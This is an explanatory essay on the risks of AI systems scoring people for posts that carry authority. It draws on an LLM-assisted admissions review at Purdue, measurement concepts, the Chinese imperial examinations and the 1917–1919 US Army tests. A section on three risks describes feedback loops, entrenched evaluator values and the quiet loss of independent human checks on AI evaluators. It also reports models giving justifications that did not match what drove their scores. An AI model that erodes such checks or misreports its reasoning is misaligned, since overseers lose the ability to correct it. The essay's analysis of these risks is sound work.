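# Risks of letting AI systems certify the human competence that allocates authority

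## How a rating of competence becomes authority

Societies give many posts, licenses and powers to people whom someone has rated competent. A medical board passes a candidate, who may then prescribe drugs. A civil service ranks its applicants, and those near the top go on to decide who gets visas and benefits. Such a rating is a certification when others accept it as sufficient proof of competence for a role or power.

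Until recently, human examiners, interviewers and committees did nearly all the work of rating competence. Employers, universities and governments now pass part of it to AI evaluators, which score, rank or recommend people, or summarize them for someone who decides. Many recent evaluators run on large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to produce and judge text. A wrong rating does more damage when the post being filled carries power over other people. It is also harder to undo when the post carries power over the evaluator itself, for instance over its criteria or training.

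### From evidence to power

To fill a post, someone usually gathers evidence about a candidate, and an evaluator turns that evidence into a score. If the score meets a cut-off, the candidate gets the post and the powers that come with it.

In 2026, Purdue University in Indiana used a language model to help choose students for a summer research program. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes the procedure. About 3,000 students applied. The program first removed everyone who didn't meet fixed requirements, such as a grade average of at least 3.2, which left about 1,200. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored each remaining student's statement of purpose from 0 to 3 on six criteria, grouped under Passion, Clarity of Purpose and Resilience. The run took about 4.6 hours and cost $25. The program's coordinator then went through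 the applicants in order of total score and flagged the strong ones.

Aggarwal and colleagues stress that the model shortlisted nobody and that the coordinator made every choice. But the coordinator reviewed 1,200 people in about four hours, or about twelve seconds each. The review could go this fast because the model had to support every score with excerpts from the statement, which the coordinator could check instead of rereading the whole statement. The score strongly influenced which files the coordinator examined closely, even though the coordinator kept final authority.

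Besides scoring people, an AI evaluator can write the criteria, conduct the interview, summarize a file, or reject people with no human involved. Its influence at the early stages is easy to overlook. A manager can overrule a score but cannot weigh an answer to a question the AI interviewer never asked, or a fact the AI summary left out.

Even at Purdue, where people wrote the criteria, the model influenced the criteria. Staff found that it did better at scoring when each level described observable behavior, so they replaced phrases like "contagious enthusiasm". The content of the criteria changed too. In the 2024 rubric, a student could earn the top mark for reflection by describing an exceptionally difficult situation and what it had taught them. The 2026 rubric reserves that mark for a prolonged personal challenge "due to societal issues". Under that wording, a student who persevered through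 a long illness gets two points out of three. The change may pick out better researchers, but Aggarwal and colleagues offer no evidence either way. If it doesn't, it reflects the evaluator's values, meaning those preferences of whoever or whatever sets the score that affect it but aren't part of competence.

The cut-off is also a choice. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared hiring models by counting every score at or above the median as "select". A rule like that passes about half of any pool, however strong or weak. Buros, an American center that reviews tests, advises users to ask how accurate a test's predictions are for people who score near the cut-off, where a single point can decide who gets the post.

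### How a language model produces a score

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. To get a score, the user assembles a text that contains instructions, criteria and the application, and ends where a number should follow. The number the model produces next is the score.

The instructions can be very short. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt for rating the fit between a résumé and a job on a scale from 1 to 10. The prompt defines 10 as an excellent fit, 7 as good, 5 as average and 1 as extremely poor, then gives the résumé and the job description. It includes no record of how earlier employees turned out, so the model has to judge the fit from those two texts and what it learned in training.

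Purdue's fuller prompt contained the whole rubric, required reasons for and against each score, and included a few statements that the coordinator had already scored as examples. The reasons help a human reader, but the model generates them in the same way as the score, so they may not be what produced it. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found models that justified a choice by "better formatting" when the two résumés had similar formatting.

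A single score also doesn't show how likely the model was to give a different one. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes a way to recover this information for ratings of research. The user requests the five most likely tokens at the score's position, keeps those that are valid scores, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.3 to a score of 2, 0.6 to 3 and 0.1 to 4. The printed score will probably be 3, but the weighted average is 2.8. Such averages can separate candidates who would otherwise tie.

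Besides scoring applications one at a time, a model can compare them in pairs and pick the better of the two, or score them against a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes both of these alternatives. Comparing pairs ranks applicants without a fixed standard, so the top applicant may still not be good enough.

### What can go wrong with a score

Reliability is how consistent a score is across repeated measurements. If two graders apply the same rubric to the same essay and give it 14 and 9 out of 18, the score is unreliable. AI evaluators can disagree as much as people do. In tests for *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a system for screening résumés, three language models reached different final judgments on 39% of the résumés. Staff at Purdue tried three OpenAI models, whose scores differed on average by about two points or less for the strongest statements and by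 four or more for those that scored below 10. Disagreement about low-scoring statements matters less if only the top applicants get in than if the cut-off is near the middle.

A consistent score can still be wrong. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) found that some evaluators gave nearly the same scores from run to run but still favored letters written by particular AI models.

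Validity is the degree to which evidence supports using a score for a given purpose. It therefore belongs to a particular use of a test rather than to the test itself, a principle central to the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, produced by the American Educational Research Association and other professional bodies. A typing test may be valid for hiring typists and worthless for choosing which of them should manage the office. For résumé screening, Castleman and colleagues set two minimum conditions: relevant qualifications must affect the choice, and irrelevant facts must not. They test the first by writing a résumé that meets a job's requirements and then adding or removing qualifications, so they know in advance which version the model should choose. This shows whether a model can recognize qualifications, but not whether those qualifications predict good work.

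To find that out, an employer needs a criterion, a later outcome to check the test against, such as a supervisor's rating after a year in the job. Good criteria are scarce. *Artificial or intelligent?*, an article on machine learning in the selection of doctors, points to a lack of consensus on what a good doctor is, which the field calls "the criterion problem". Researchers have often fallen back on supervisors' ratings. That is reasonable unless the supervisors share the evaluator's values, in which case they will rate agreeable recruits highly and the check will confirm the evaluator's preference instead of exposing it.

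Measurement bias is a difference in scores between equally competent people, as when two equally good accountants get different scores because one has a foreign-sounding name. Equal scores across groups do not prove that a tool measures competence, since a tool that gave everybody a 7 would also produce them. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI platforms and found several that looked relatively unbiased because they could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant.

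The problem of selective labels is that performance is visible only for people who were selected, so wrongful rejections stay hidden. An employer who turns away everyone below 12 points will never learn which of them would have excelled. Bail is the standard example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that once a defendant is jailed before trial, nobody can observe whether that defendant would have come to court. A literature survey in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found the same problem in hiring, student placement, medical diagnosis and lending. More generally, D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process that the system is meant to improve. An AI evaluator that repeats its predecessor's wrongful rejections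 will therefore look accurate when tested on the predecessor's records.

A score also changes how people who want the post behave. Goodhart's law holds that a measure used as a target stops measuring well. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks had turned measures of money into targets and the link between those measures and inflation had in most cases broken down. Purdue's rubric gives full marks on one criterion to students who mention both professional development and a Purdue department or professor. Once applicants know this, they will mention both, and the criterion will mostly measure whether an applicant has seen the rubric.

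### An illustration with numbers

The following invented example shows how much an evaluator's values can change a selection while the selection still appears to work.

Suppose every candidate has a level of competence, C, and a level of agreement with the evaluator's values, V. C and V are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator scores each candidate as C + 0.5V, and the candidates with the top 10% of scores get the post.

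The variance of the score is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.118. Its correlation with C is 1/1.118, or 0.894, and its correlation with V is 0.5/1.118, or 0.447. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying 1.755 by each correlation gives the average C and V of the people who get in.

| Illustration: the top 10% of candidates | Score is C alone | Score is C + 0.5V |
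|---|---|---|
| Average competence | 1.755 | 1.57 |
| Average agreement with the evaluator's values | 0 | 0.78 |
| Share who agree more than the average candidate | 50% | about 80% |

Selection by this evaluator raises competence about a tenth less than a pure test of competence would. The recruits are still far better than candidates chosen at random, and an employer who looked only at their work would find little wrong. But four in five of them lean the evaluator's way, compared with half of all candidates, and about a third of the places go to people whom a pure test would have left out.

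The usual check would probably miss this, because the score still correlates with competence at about 0.64 among those hired, which is higher than most real hiring tools achieve. The correlation is lower than 0.894 because excluding the weaker candidates narrows the range of scores. Someone who had measured V would notice the shift immediately, but few employers have a reason to measure it, and the people it kept out don't work for them.

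These results depend on the assumptions. The weight of 0.5 is a guess, not an estimate from any real evaluator, and a weight of 0.1 reduces the average shift in V to about 0.17. Competence and agreement may also be related in practice. With bell curves, a stricter cut-off always selects people who are more competent on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this depends on how often the gap between the measure and the true goal takes extreme values. If large gaps are common enough, optimizing the measure harder either does nothing for the goal (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or damages it (the strong form). This risk is greater for an evaluator that selects only the top one in ten thousand than for one that selects half.

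### The case for testing

An institution that drops a flawed test still has to choose people, and the older methods have a poor record. Institutions often adopted examinations as a remedy for patronage. The US Congress passed the Pendleton Act in 1883 to fill some federal posts by competitive examination instead of party loyalty. Rejected candidates can at least ask to see their test scores.

Tests can also predict how people will do in a job. SIOP, the American society of industrial and organizational psychologists, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that its field has spent over a century building tests and linking their scores to later job performance, absenteeism and accidents. The society's members make such tests for a living, but others can check the claimed link to later outcomes, and interviewers seldom offer a similar claim to support their hunches.

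Unaided human judgment is biased and inconsistent. Webster cites an audit in which Black graduates of universities such as Harvard and Stanford received only as many calls from employers as White graduates of much less selective universities. Aggarwal and colleagues point to studies in which grades varied with the time of day and the grader's fatigue. They argue that a model with a human checker should be compared with the human process that came before it. That seems right, but their own evidence cannot settle the comparison because they checked the model's scores against human scores only informally.

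Comparing the two on accuracy alone would miss a difference in how the recruits lean as a group. If each candidate in the invented example met a different examiner, each with unrelated leanings of the same strength, the loss of competence would be exactly the same. But the leanings would point in all directions, so the recruits as a group would not drift toward any one of them. A single AI evaluator used on everybody pushes the whole group in one direction. So does a body of human examiners who share one education and one outlook, so the problem is much older than AI.

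### Three risks

A feedback loop is a process in which the people an evaluator selects help to shape the next evaluator or the standard it uses. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which Webster describes, shows half of such a loop. Amazon trained it on ten years of its own résumé data, and the tool learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon eventually abandoned the tool, but if it had stayed in use, its choices would have become training data for the next one, completing the loop. The loop is more direct where AI interviews are used to choose the experts who train and grade AI. Loops can also do good, because competent recruits may write a better test than the one they passed. The main concern is whether anything outside the loop can correct it.

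The second risk is that the evaluator's values become entrenched. One round of selection can shift a group toward those values, and a later round under a different evaluator can reverse the shift. Entrenchment begins when the people who can change the standard hold their posts because they fit it. They may sincerely believe in the standard, since doing well on a test gives a person reason to think it finds good people. Evidence of entrenchment would be a lasting shift in some trait unrelated to job performance, along with a standard that stays in place despite evidence against it.

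The last is the loss of human checks on AI. An independent check is a person, record or measure that can show an evaluator is wrong and that the evaluator did not choose or produce. Such checks can disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. A reviewer with twelve seconds per file comes to rely on the score, and an organization that stops training human graders soon has nobody who could regrade a sample. If an AI evaluator helps pick the reviewers, they may be capable but still share its blind spots, so their agreement with it is only weak evidence that it is right.

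## The Chinese imperial examinations and the values of the examiner

For about 1,300 years, until 1905, China's emperors recruited officials through written examinations known as *keju*. Under the Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1911) dynasties, most men could in principle enter, and clerks went to great trouble to hide candidates' identities from the examiners. But the essays had to follow one school's reading of the Confucian classics, so even impartial marking filled the government with men trained in that school.

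### Levels, quotas and rewards

A candidate began with local tests in his county and prefecture. If he passed, he became a licentiate and could take the provincial examination, held every three years. If he passed that, he went to the capital for the metropolitan examination and then the palace examination, where the emperor presided. *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion, 1400–1900* (Elman 2014) gives the numbers of candidates around 1500, when China had at least 150 million people. *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia 2015) describes the rewards.

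| Level | Candidates around 1500 | What success brought |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 1.5 million | Exemption from taxes and corporal punishment, and a chance to earn money by teaching, assisting officials or managing local affairs |
| Provincial | 75,000 | Eligibility for lower offices |
| Metropolitan and palace | 6,000 | The title of palace graduate (*jinshi*) and, for many, high office |

The Qing dynasty's 112 national examinations produced about 27,000 palace graduates, or roughly 240 per examination. Over 90% of the 4,200 key officials whom Bai and Jia traced were palace graduates.

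The government decided in advance how many candidates from each area could pass, so a man's chances depended on where he lived as well as on how he wrote. Most local quotas were 8, 12, 15 or 20, depending roughly on a place's administrative rank, and they hardly changed as populations grew. In the mid-Qing, about two million men competed for around 30,000 local places at each sitting, a pass rate of 1.5%. For the top-level examination, the Ming court reserved 60% of the places for the south and 40% for the north in 1425, because candidates from the richer south would otherwise have taken too many.

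Most candidates failed, and many kept trying. Gui Youguang (1506–1571) failed the provincial examination six times, passed it at 34 and became a palace graduate at 59.

### Hiding the candidate from the examiner

Under the Tang dynasty (618–907), candidates could send examiners samples of their writing beforehand, and examiners openly considered their reputations. The Song dynasty (960–1279) ended this. Officials covered the names on the exam papers, and clerks recopied every essay so that nobody could recognize the handwriting. Later, the sons of central government officials had to sit the examination in their fathers' home prefectures, away from the capital. Punishments were severe, and in 1781 the emperor had 56 officials in Gansu province executed for selling degrees.

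Recopying essays hid a candidate's handwriting but had to preserve his words, so cheats turned to code words. *History of Education and Literacy in China* describes a scheme from the mid-19th century in which examiners used them to identify the essays of favored candidates, whose poor papers they could then swap for better ones. The authorities caught the examiners and beheaded them.

Still, the safeguards seem to have worked fairly well. Huang and Yang's *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism* uses data on 12,752 Ming candidates, with the number of wives as a proxy for wealth and the father's post as a measure of political connections. Neither had a detectable effect on results at the first two levels, where the marking was anonymous. In the palace examination, where examiners knew the candidates' identities, men from wealthy families did worse. Huang and Yang think the throne was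 keeping power away from people who had their own power base. Counting wives is a crude way to measure wealth, and the comparison leaves out everyone too poor to compete. But one would expect this pattern if anonymity kept examiners from acting on preferences for or against certain families.

### How the syllabus shaped the governing class

Anonymity kept an examiner from judging a candidate's family. It had no effect on his idea of a good answer.

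In 1313 the Mongol rulers of the Yuan dynasty revived the examinations and adopted the teachings of the philosopher Zhu Xi (1130–1200) and his forerunner Cheng Yi as the orthodox standard. The Ming and Qing kept both. Candidates had to interpret the Confucian classics as Zhu Xi did in his commentaries. Yasheng Huang's *The exam that broke society* (2023) describes this curriculum as teaching subordination to the ruler, to elders and to men. In Elman's less one-sided account, educated men also learned that a dynasty was illegitimate if it did not live up to classical ideals.

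The Ming also fixed the form of the answer. The "eight-legged essay" had eight sections, starting with one that "broke open" the topic, and had to include six to twelve pairs of matching sentences. Elman notes that examiners could use the format as a grid to grade faster. It probably also made their marks more reliable, though not necessarily more valid.

These rules perpetuated themselves. Once the court had set the standard, families who wanted a son in office had him taught to it, in some cases from the age of three. They arranged this privately because the government's schools had become testing centers that did little teaching. Many of the teachers had failed the examinations themselves and taught what they had studied. After a decade or more of preparation, the candidate wrote his essay, and examiners who had succeeded under the same rules picked the essays that met them best. The successful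 candidates took office, and some later became examiners. According to Huang, in an interview for ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation*, the best graduates of the palace examination designed later examinations. Graduates also tutored the emperors, so the one person who could have changed the standard on his own authority had learned it from men who owed their careers to it.

Covering the candidates' names affected only the marking. It may even have made the system more self-reinforcing, since a powerful patron could no longer push an unorthodox candidate through.

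The problem of selective labels applies here too, since men who failed the examinations seldom governed. A reform in 1712 provides rare evidence about such men. The Qing government changed the provincial quotas to even out pass rates, which let in men from provinces that had done poorly. *The Short- and Long-Run Effects of Affirmative Action* reports that more candidates from these provinces won posts afterward, with no loss of performance. Some of the men the old quotas excluded would probably have done the job just as well. However, the finding is based on career outcomes, which depended partly on superiors who had passed the same examinations.

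### What happened when the examinations ended

Foreign wars eventually turned the court against the examinations. China lost a series of wars between 1839 and 1895, and many intellectuals blamed a system that tested the classics and ignored science and engineering. In 1901 the government relaxed the essay format, and in January 1904 it approved a plan to phase the examinations out over ten years. Then Japan, which had modernized its schools, defeated Russia. On September 2, 1905, the Empress Dowager Cixi abolished the examinations at every level, less than seven years before the dynasty fell.

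Bai and Jia asked whether abolishing the exams helped bring down the Qing dynasty. The local quotas were old and set in coarse steps, so some prefectures had far more places per head than others, and more to lose. Bai and Jia collected the home prefectures of 1,277 men who joined revolutionary groups between 1900 and 1906, and compared how recruitment changed after the abolition across 262 prefectures. After 1905, a prefecture with about twice as many places per head as another was 7.7 percentage points more likely to produce at least one revolutionary in a given year, a large effect given the average probability of 16%. Such a prefecture was also about five percentage points more likely to see an early uprising in 1911, against an average of 15%.

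Prefectures with high quotas do not seem to have been more rebellious in general, because quotas did not predict where the earlier Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901 broke out. Its participants were mostly landless peasants with no stake in the examinations. The link between quotas and later revolt also held when Bai and Jia used geography to isolate the part of the quota that had nothing to do with a prefecture's politics. Counties tended to form around small rivers and each county got its own quota, so prefectures with many small rivers ended up with more examination places.

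The timing is the weakest point. The largest revolutionary group was founded in August 1905, only weeks before the abolition, so a surge in recruits that autumn was likely anyway. Bai and Jia show that quotas were not significantly linked to who joined in July and August, but were after September 2. Two months is a short baseline, though data from Guangdong province going back to 1894 also show no earlier link. In the final version of the study, published in *Econometrica* in 2016, Bai and Jia concluded that the pattern best fits frustration among would-be elites, men who had hoped to rise through the examinations and no longer could.

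If that is right, a test that allocates power will have many defenders who have not passed it, because anyone who has spent ten years preparing could lose the benefit of that work if the standard changes. A government may therefore find the test dangerous to drop even if it comes to believe that the test measures the wrong thing.

The hope of promotion had also discouraged corruption among local elites, who collected surtaxes to pay for public goods and could lose their chance at a higher degree if they were caught. *The Making of Bad Gentry* (2022) argues that abolishing the exams removed this incentive, and finds more protests against local elites in prefectures where the prospects of promotion had been better. Some of the unrest after 1905 may therefore reflect worse local government as well as blocked careers.

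Other effects have lasted into this century. Chen, Kung and Ma (2020), in *Long Live Keju! The Persistent Effects of China’s Civil Examination System*, compared 278 prefectures by the number of palace graduates they had produced under the Ming and Qing, relative to population. People in prefectures with twice as many graduates had 8.5% more years of schooling in 2010. Chen and colleagues attribute the effect more to schools, social ties and inherited attitudes toward education than to the political elites that the examinations created. However, Li and Wang (2022), in *Understanding the long‐term effects of Keju*, find that people in the prefectures with many palace graduates are less likely to be entrepreneurs today. The examinations appear to have changed the values of whole communities, including the great majority of families that never produced an official.

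### Did the examinations strengthen autocracy?

Huang thinks the examinations strengthened the emperor's rule, mainly by leaving him without rivals. In medieval Europe an ambitious man could rise through the church, the nobility, commerce or a university, and each could resist a king. In China the examinations became so attractive that they drew talent away from everything else. Candidates spent their best years on the classics, and those who succeeded depended on the throne for their position. Britain and the United States also adopted civil service examinations, but Huang points out that they did so in the 19th century, when legislatures, parties and courts were already strong enough to restrain a bureaucracy.

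Chen, Fan and Huang (2023) reach a similar conclusion from the careers of 5,353 officials between 265 and 1644. (This Huang is Zhichen Huang, a different scholar.) They find that as the examinations brought in more commoners, members of the elite became more exposed to purges outside the law and died younger. They argue that the old nobility had restrained the emperor, and that the examinations removed it without putting another restraint in its place.

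The two accounts seem to conflict. In the ChinaTalk interview, Yasheng Huang says that emperors had often executed ministers who disagreed with them, but that once the examinations were established such ministers usually resigned instead, because they accepted the system even when they disliked a policy. Chen and colleagues find that life at court became more dangerous. Both could be true if open disputes became milder while purges became more common. But the accounts differ on how the examinations strengthened the throne, and only Huang's depends on what candidates had to study, since a test of pure mathematics might have displaced the nobility just as well.

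Huang's further claim, that the examinations slowed Chinese invention, is more doubtful. The Song dynasty expanded them and was also one of the most inventive periods in Chinese history, credited with gunpowder, printing and the compass. Huang concedes that this is a challenge. He replies that the centuries before the examinations still score higher when he weights inventions by importance, but that result depends heavily on the weights.

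### Open recruitment and a changing syllabus

One defense of the examinations is that the alternative, for much of Chinese history, was appointment by birth or recommendation. Huang himself cites the historian Ping-ti Ho, who found that more than half of the men who earned the provincial degree had no ancestor with that degree. Under the Ming, merchants' sons gained the legal right to take the examinations.

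Elman accepts that the examinations brought new families into government but denies that they offered open mobility. Peasants, traders and artisans, about 90% of the population, were missing from the highest graduates and rare even among the men who failed at the local level. Few of them could afford years of lessons in classical Chinese, a written language far from everyday speech. Bai and Jia cite a more generous estimate, based on one region, that 30 to 40% of late Qing households owned enough land to support a candidate. Even on that estimate, most families could not do so. Elman instead describes a "circulation" of elites, with gentry, merchant and military families moving up and down.

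Elman also rejects the view that the system never changed. The Ming dropped poetry from the examinations in 1370, and the Qing restored it in 1756. From 1787, candidates had to know all five Confucian classics instead of one. Policy questions covered astronomy, the calendar and natural anomalies, and by the late 18th century they reflected the work of a new school of scholars who studied the classics as historical texts. Elman writes in his encyclopedia article *Examination Systems, China* that examiners sometimes resisted the court, and that questioning from within gave the system credibility with outsiders.

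Elman adds that examiners had far too many essays to read with care, which made the final rankings haphazard, and he warns against seeing the work of tired men as a coherent campaign to impose orthodoxy. This is a good reason to doubt that the marking sorted candidates finely by belief. But it matters less for the governing class as a whole, because even if the winners had been drawn by lot from the men in the hall, nearly all of them would have grown up studying Zhu Xi. An examination can spread its author's values through the preparation it requires, however fair or careless the marking is.

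Because examiners disagreed, a man who failed under one panel might pass under another three years later. Candidates would lose this second chance if a single AI evaluator chose all the experts who train and grade AI. The court could also overrule its examiners and rewrite the syllabus, as it did in 1370, 1756 and 1787. None of those revisions removed Zhu Xi's teachings, which remained the orthodox standard into the last years of the examinations.

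## The US Army intelligence tests of 1917 to 1919 and what was built on them

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, its army had to sort large numbers of draftees and find officers to lead them. Psychologists under Robert Yerkes, then president of the American Psychological Association, offered to test recruits' intelligence, and by early 1919 they had tested about 1.7 million men. The scores made little difference to most soldiers but mattered more after the war, when campaigners cited them as a reason to keep immigrants out. One of the army's psychologists also reused several of the question types in the first SAT, the American college admissions test.

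### Alpha, Beta and the letter grades

Yerkes's team started from a scale of 54 short tests that Alfred Binet and Theodore Simon had devised in France to find children who needed extra teaching. Behavioral Scientist's *Psychologists Go to War* recounts that the American psychologists Henry Goddard and Lewis Terman instead treated the scale as a measure of inborn intelligence. Both men joined Yerkes's committee.

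According to *Measuring the Mental Strength of an Army* (Yerkes, 1918), the committee offered the army testing as a way to weed out men with mental deficiencies, spread ability evenly across units, help personnel officers assign men, and pick out exceptional recruits for special responsibility or for the Officers' Training Camps.

Binet's method needed one examiner per person, which was far too slow, so the psychologists wrote group tests. Carl Brigham, who helped prepare the tests, describes them in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923). The Alpha test was for men who could read English. It had eight parts, including arithmetic, synonyms and antonyms, number series, analogies and general information, and one examiner could give it to 200 men at once. The Beta test was for men who couldn't read English or didn't speak it. Its seven parts used mazes, drawings of stacked cubes, rows of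 symbols and incomplete pictures. The examiner mimed the instructions while a silent demonstrator worked examples on a blackboard, and orderlies walked among the men saying "Do it" and "Hurry up".

Clerks added up a man's points and converted the total to a letter from A down to D−. On Alpha, answering about 65% of the items correctly earned an A, and about 50% earned a B. Men who did badly on Alpha were supposed to take Beta, and men who did badly on Beta were supposed to see an examiner one-on-one. The camps often lacked the time and staff for this.

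### How far officers relied on the grades

The psychologists sent each man's grade to his camp's personnel officer. They had some evidence that the grades could help in choosing officers. Among 1,375 candidates at Officers' Training Camps, about nine in ten of those graded A or B received commissions, and nearly three in five of those graded below C+ failed.

That is a strong relationship, but the people awarding commissions may have known the grades, in which case the scores partly produced the outcome they seemed to predict. About two in five of the candidates below C+ also became officers, and a strict cut-off at that grade would have excluded them.

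The psychologists also compared test grades with officers' opinions. Sixty company commanders each named their ten best and ten poorest privates, and the "best" men had clearly higher grades. Leaving out everyone in the middle makes such a gap look larger than it would across a whole company. Still, the results of a test lasting under an hour broadly matched the judgment of officers who had watched their men for weeks.

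The psychologists also judged each part of Alpha partly by how well it separated officers from enlisted men. Nearly half the officers were college graduates, so this criterion favored questions that educated men could answer. At Camp Lee in Virginia, the psychologists compared 164 captains with 200 enlisted men who had the same high overall grades. The general information test separated the two groups best, while the enlisted men did better at arithmetic. Dropping the arithmetic and keeping the general information would have made the test better at identifying men who were already captains, but not necessarily men who would make good captains.

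Some commanders ignored the grades entirely, while others used them to balance their units, according to *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019), which draws on the historian John Carson's 1993 study of the program. A low score sometimes blocked a promotion, but a high score wasn't enough to earn one, and the army discharged nobody on a score alone. Carson reads the brisk, barked instructions of both tests as an attempt to make an academic exercise fit military life.

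The attempt only partly worked. A committee of the General Staff refused to pay for special testing buildings, and a camp newspaper printed a verse about the "valiant, bespectacled psychos" who would defeat the Kaiser with pencils (reproduced in History Matters' *The March of the Psychos*). But 13 of the 14 officers who reported on testing at Camp Hancock in Georgia were favorable. Their reports come from the official history written by the psychologists themselves, who had every reason to include praise, though they also printed the fourteenth officer's complaint.

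### Crisco, phonographs and years in America

Men taking the Alpha test had to say whether Crisco was a patent medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food product, and what Christy Mathewson was famous for (baseball). Another version of the test, excerpted in History Matters' *IQ Tests Go to War*, included a question about what Bull Durham was (tobacco). Beta avoided words, but in its picture test men had to draw the missing part of a phonograph or a tennis court, which is hard for anyone who has never seen one.

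Men took the tests in mess halls and storage buildings, sometimes sitting on the floor, and an officer at Camp Hancock complained that those at the back couldn't hear properly. The rule for deciding who could read well enough to take the Alpha test changed from camp to camp and, Brigham admits, sometimes from week to week.

These problems matter more because they did not affect everyone equally. To compare groups, the army's statisticians converted results from Alpha, Beta and the individual examinations to one "combined scale" running from 0 to 25. Brigham's figures for white draftees show a steady pattern.

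| Years lived in the United States | Men | Average score | Share who took Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 3,576 | 11.41 | 19% |
| 6–10 | 4,287 | 11.74 | 26% |
| 11–15 | 1,897 | 12.47 | 41% |
| 16–20 | 771 | 13.55 | 66% |
| Over 20 | 764 | 13.82 | 73% |
| Born in the United States | 81,465 | 13.77 | – |

Living in a country can't change inborn ability, so if that was what the tests measured, the table could be explained only if each wave of immigrants had been less able than the one before or if the less able kept leaving. Yerkes's team left the question open. Brigham thought, probably correctly, that departures could explain only a little of the rise. He concluded that immigrants were getting less intelligent.

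His main argument was that if English and schooling explained the rise, scores should have gone up on Alpha and stayed flat on Beta, but both rose by about 1.1 points. This argument works only if Beta scores didn't depend on acquired knowledge, and they did. The test rewarded men who were used to pencils, written numbers, printed puzzles and working against the clock. One examiner later remembered men who had never held a pencil before straining over the questions.

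Familiarity explains other features of the table more easily. The upper age limit of the draft was 31, so the men who had lived in America for more than 16 years had arrived at 15 or younger, and many must have gone to American schools. Those are the two groups that scored about as well as the native-born. The share taking Alpha also rose sharply, as one would expect if people were learning English. Suppose the newest arrivals had kept their average score on each test but had taken Alpha as often as the longest-settled men did. Their overall average would have been about 12.8 instead of 11.4, which closes more than half the gap. (This assumes that men who learned English would then have scored like those who already knew it, and some of them might not have.)

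Comparing men with similar schooling supports the same conclusion. Warne and colleagues note that among men who had left school after fourth grade, immigrants scored slightly higher than native-born white recruits on both tests. Among those with an eighth-grade education, the native-born led on Beta by only 1.9 points out of 118. Some real change in who was emigrating is still possible, since the army tested different men at one moment and didn't follow the same men over time. But Brigham's explanation requires both a steady decline in immigrants' inborn ability and the coincidence that men who had come as children almost exactly matched the native-born average, while the other explanation requires only that people learn.

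Brigham anticipated the objection that the tests might contain something "typically American" and argued that this would be an advantage: "Inability to respond to a 'typically American' situation is obviously an undesirable trait." He was no longer defending the test as a measure of intelligence, but defending its preference for people who were already assimilated. This is a clear case of an evaluator's values entering a score that is presented as a measure of competence.

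### Gould's attack on Beta and the reply

The best-known critic of the tests is the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, whose *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) used them to show how prejudice can distort science. New Learning Online's *Yerkes’ Army Intelligence Tests* reprints a passage in which Gould describes Yerkes's committee as made up of the leading American hereditarians, who thought that intelligence was mostly inborn. Gould argued that the Beta test's contents were culturally biased, its time limits absurd and its instructions so bewildering that frightened recruits couldn't have shown any ability. He gave the test to 53 of his Harvard students. Most got an A, but six got a C, and most of the class couldn't finish several parts.

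Warne and colleagues checked the army's records and found that Gould had overstated his case. He had presented the complaint from Camp Hancock as the view of the chief tester, but it came from one of 14 officers, none of whom did any testing. He wrote of "vast numbers" of men scoring zero, but on average only about 5% scored zero on any one part of Beta, and the designers had dropped several trial parts because they produced too many zeros. The 5% comes from men who could also take Alpha, so the figure for the men Beta was meant for was probably higher. The psychologists had also tried longer time limits and found that they made the test too easy.

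Warne's group also gave Beta to 205 students at a Utah university that admits nearly all applicants. Only 14% got an A, against 58% of Gould's students. Scores correlated at 0.38 with the students' reported results on the ACT, another college admissions test, and at only 0.14 with their college grades. The total score's reliability was low, at 0.49. The wartime evidence for Beta is stronger, because scores then correlated at 0.81 with Alpha and at 0.73 with Terman's version of the Binet scale.

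Warne and colleagues then tested Gould's claim that unfamiliar written numbers had hindered some men. If he was right, the three parts of Beta that used numbers should have measured something partly separate from the other four. In two samples of wartime recruits, the abilities measured by the two groups of parts correlated at 0.975, so they were practically the same. Warne and colleagues had registered their main analyses in advance because, as they acknowledge, they began with a favorable view of the army psychologists and a poor one of Gould's book.

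Their defense of Beta seems right within limits. The test ranked individuals well enough to help decide who needed a closer look, which is roughly what the army wanted. But its correlation with Alpha can be calculated only for men who were able to take Alpha, so it shows little about how well Beta worked for those who weren't. A test can also rank Italians sensibly among Italians and Swedes among Swedes while scoring every Italian a few points too low. Finding one general ability behind the scores doesn't rule this out. Warne and colleagues accept that uneven literacy screening made some comparisons between groups questionable, and they identify the picture test as the part of Beta that required cultural knowledge.

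### From recruits to immigrants

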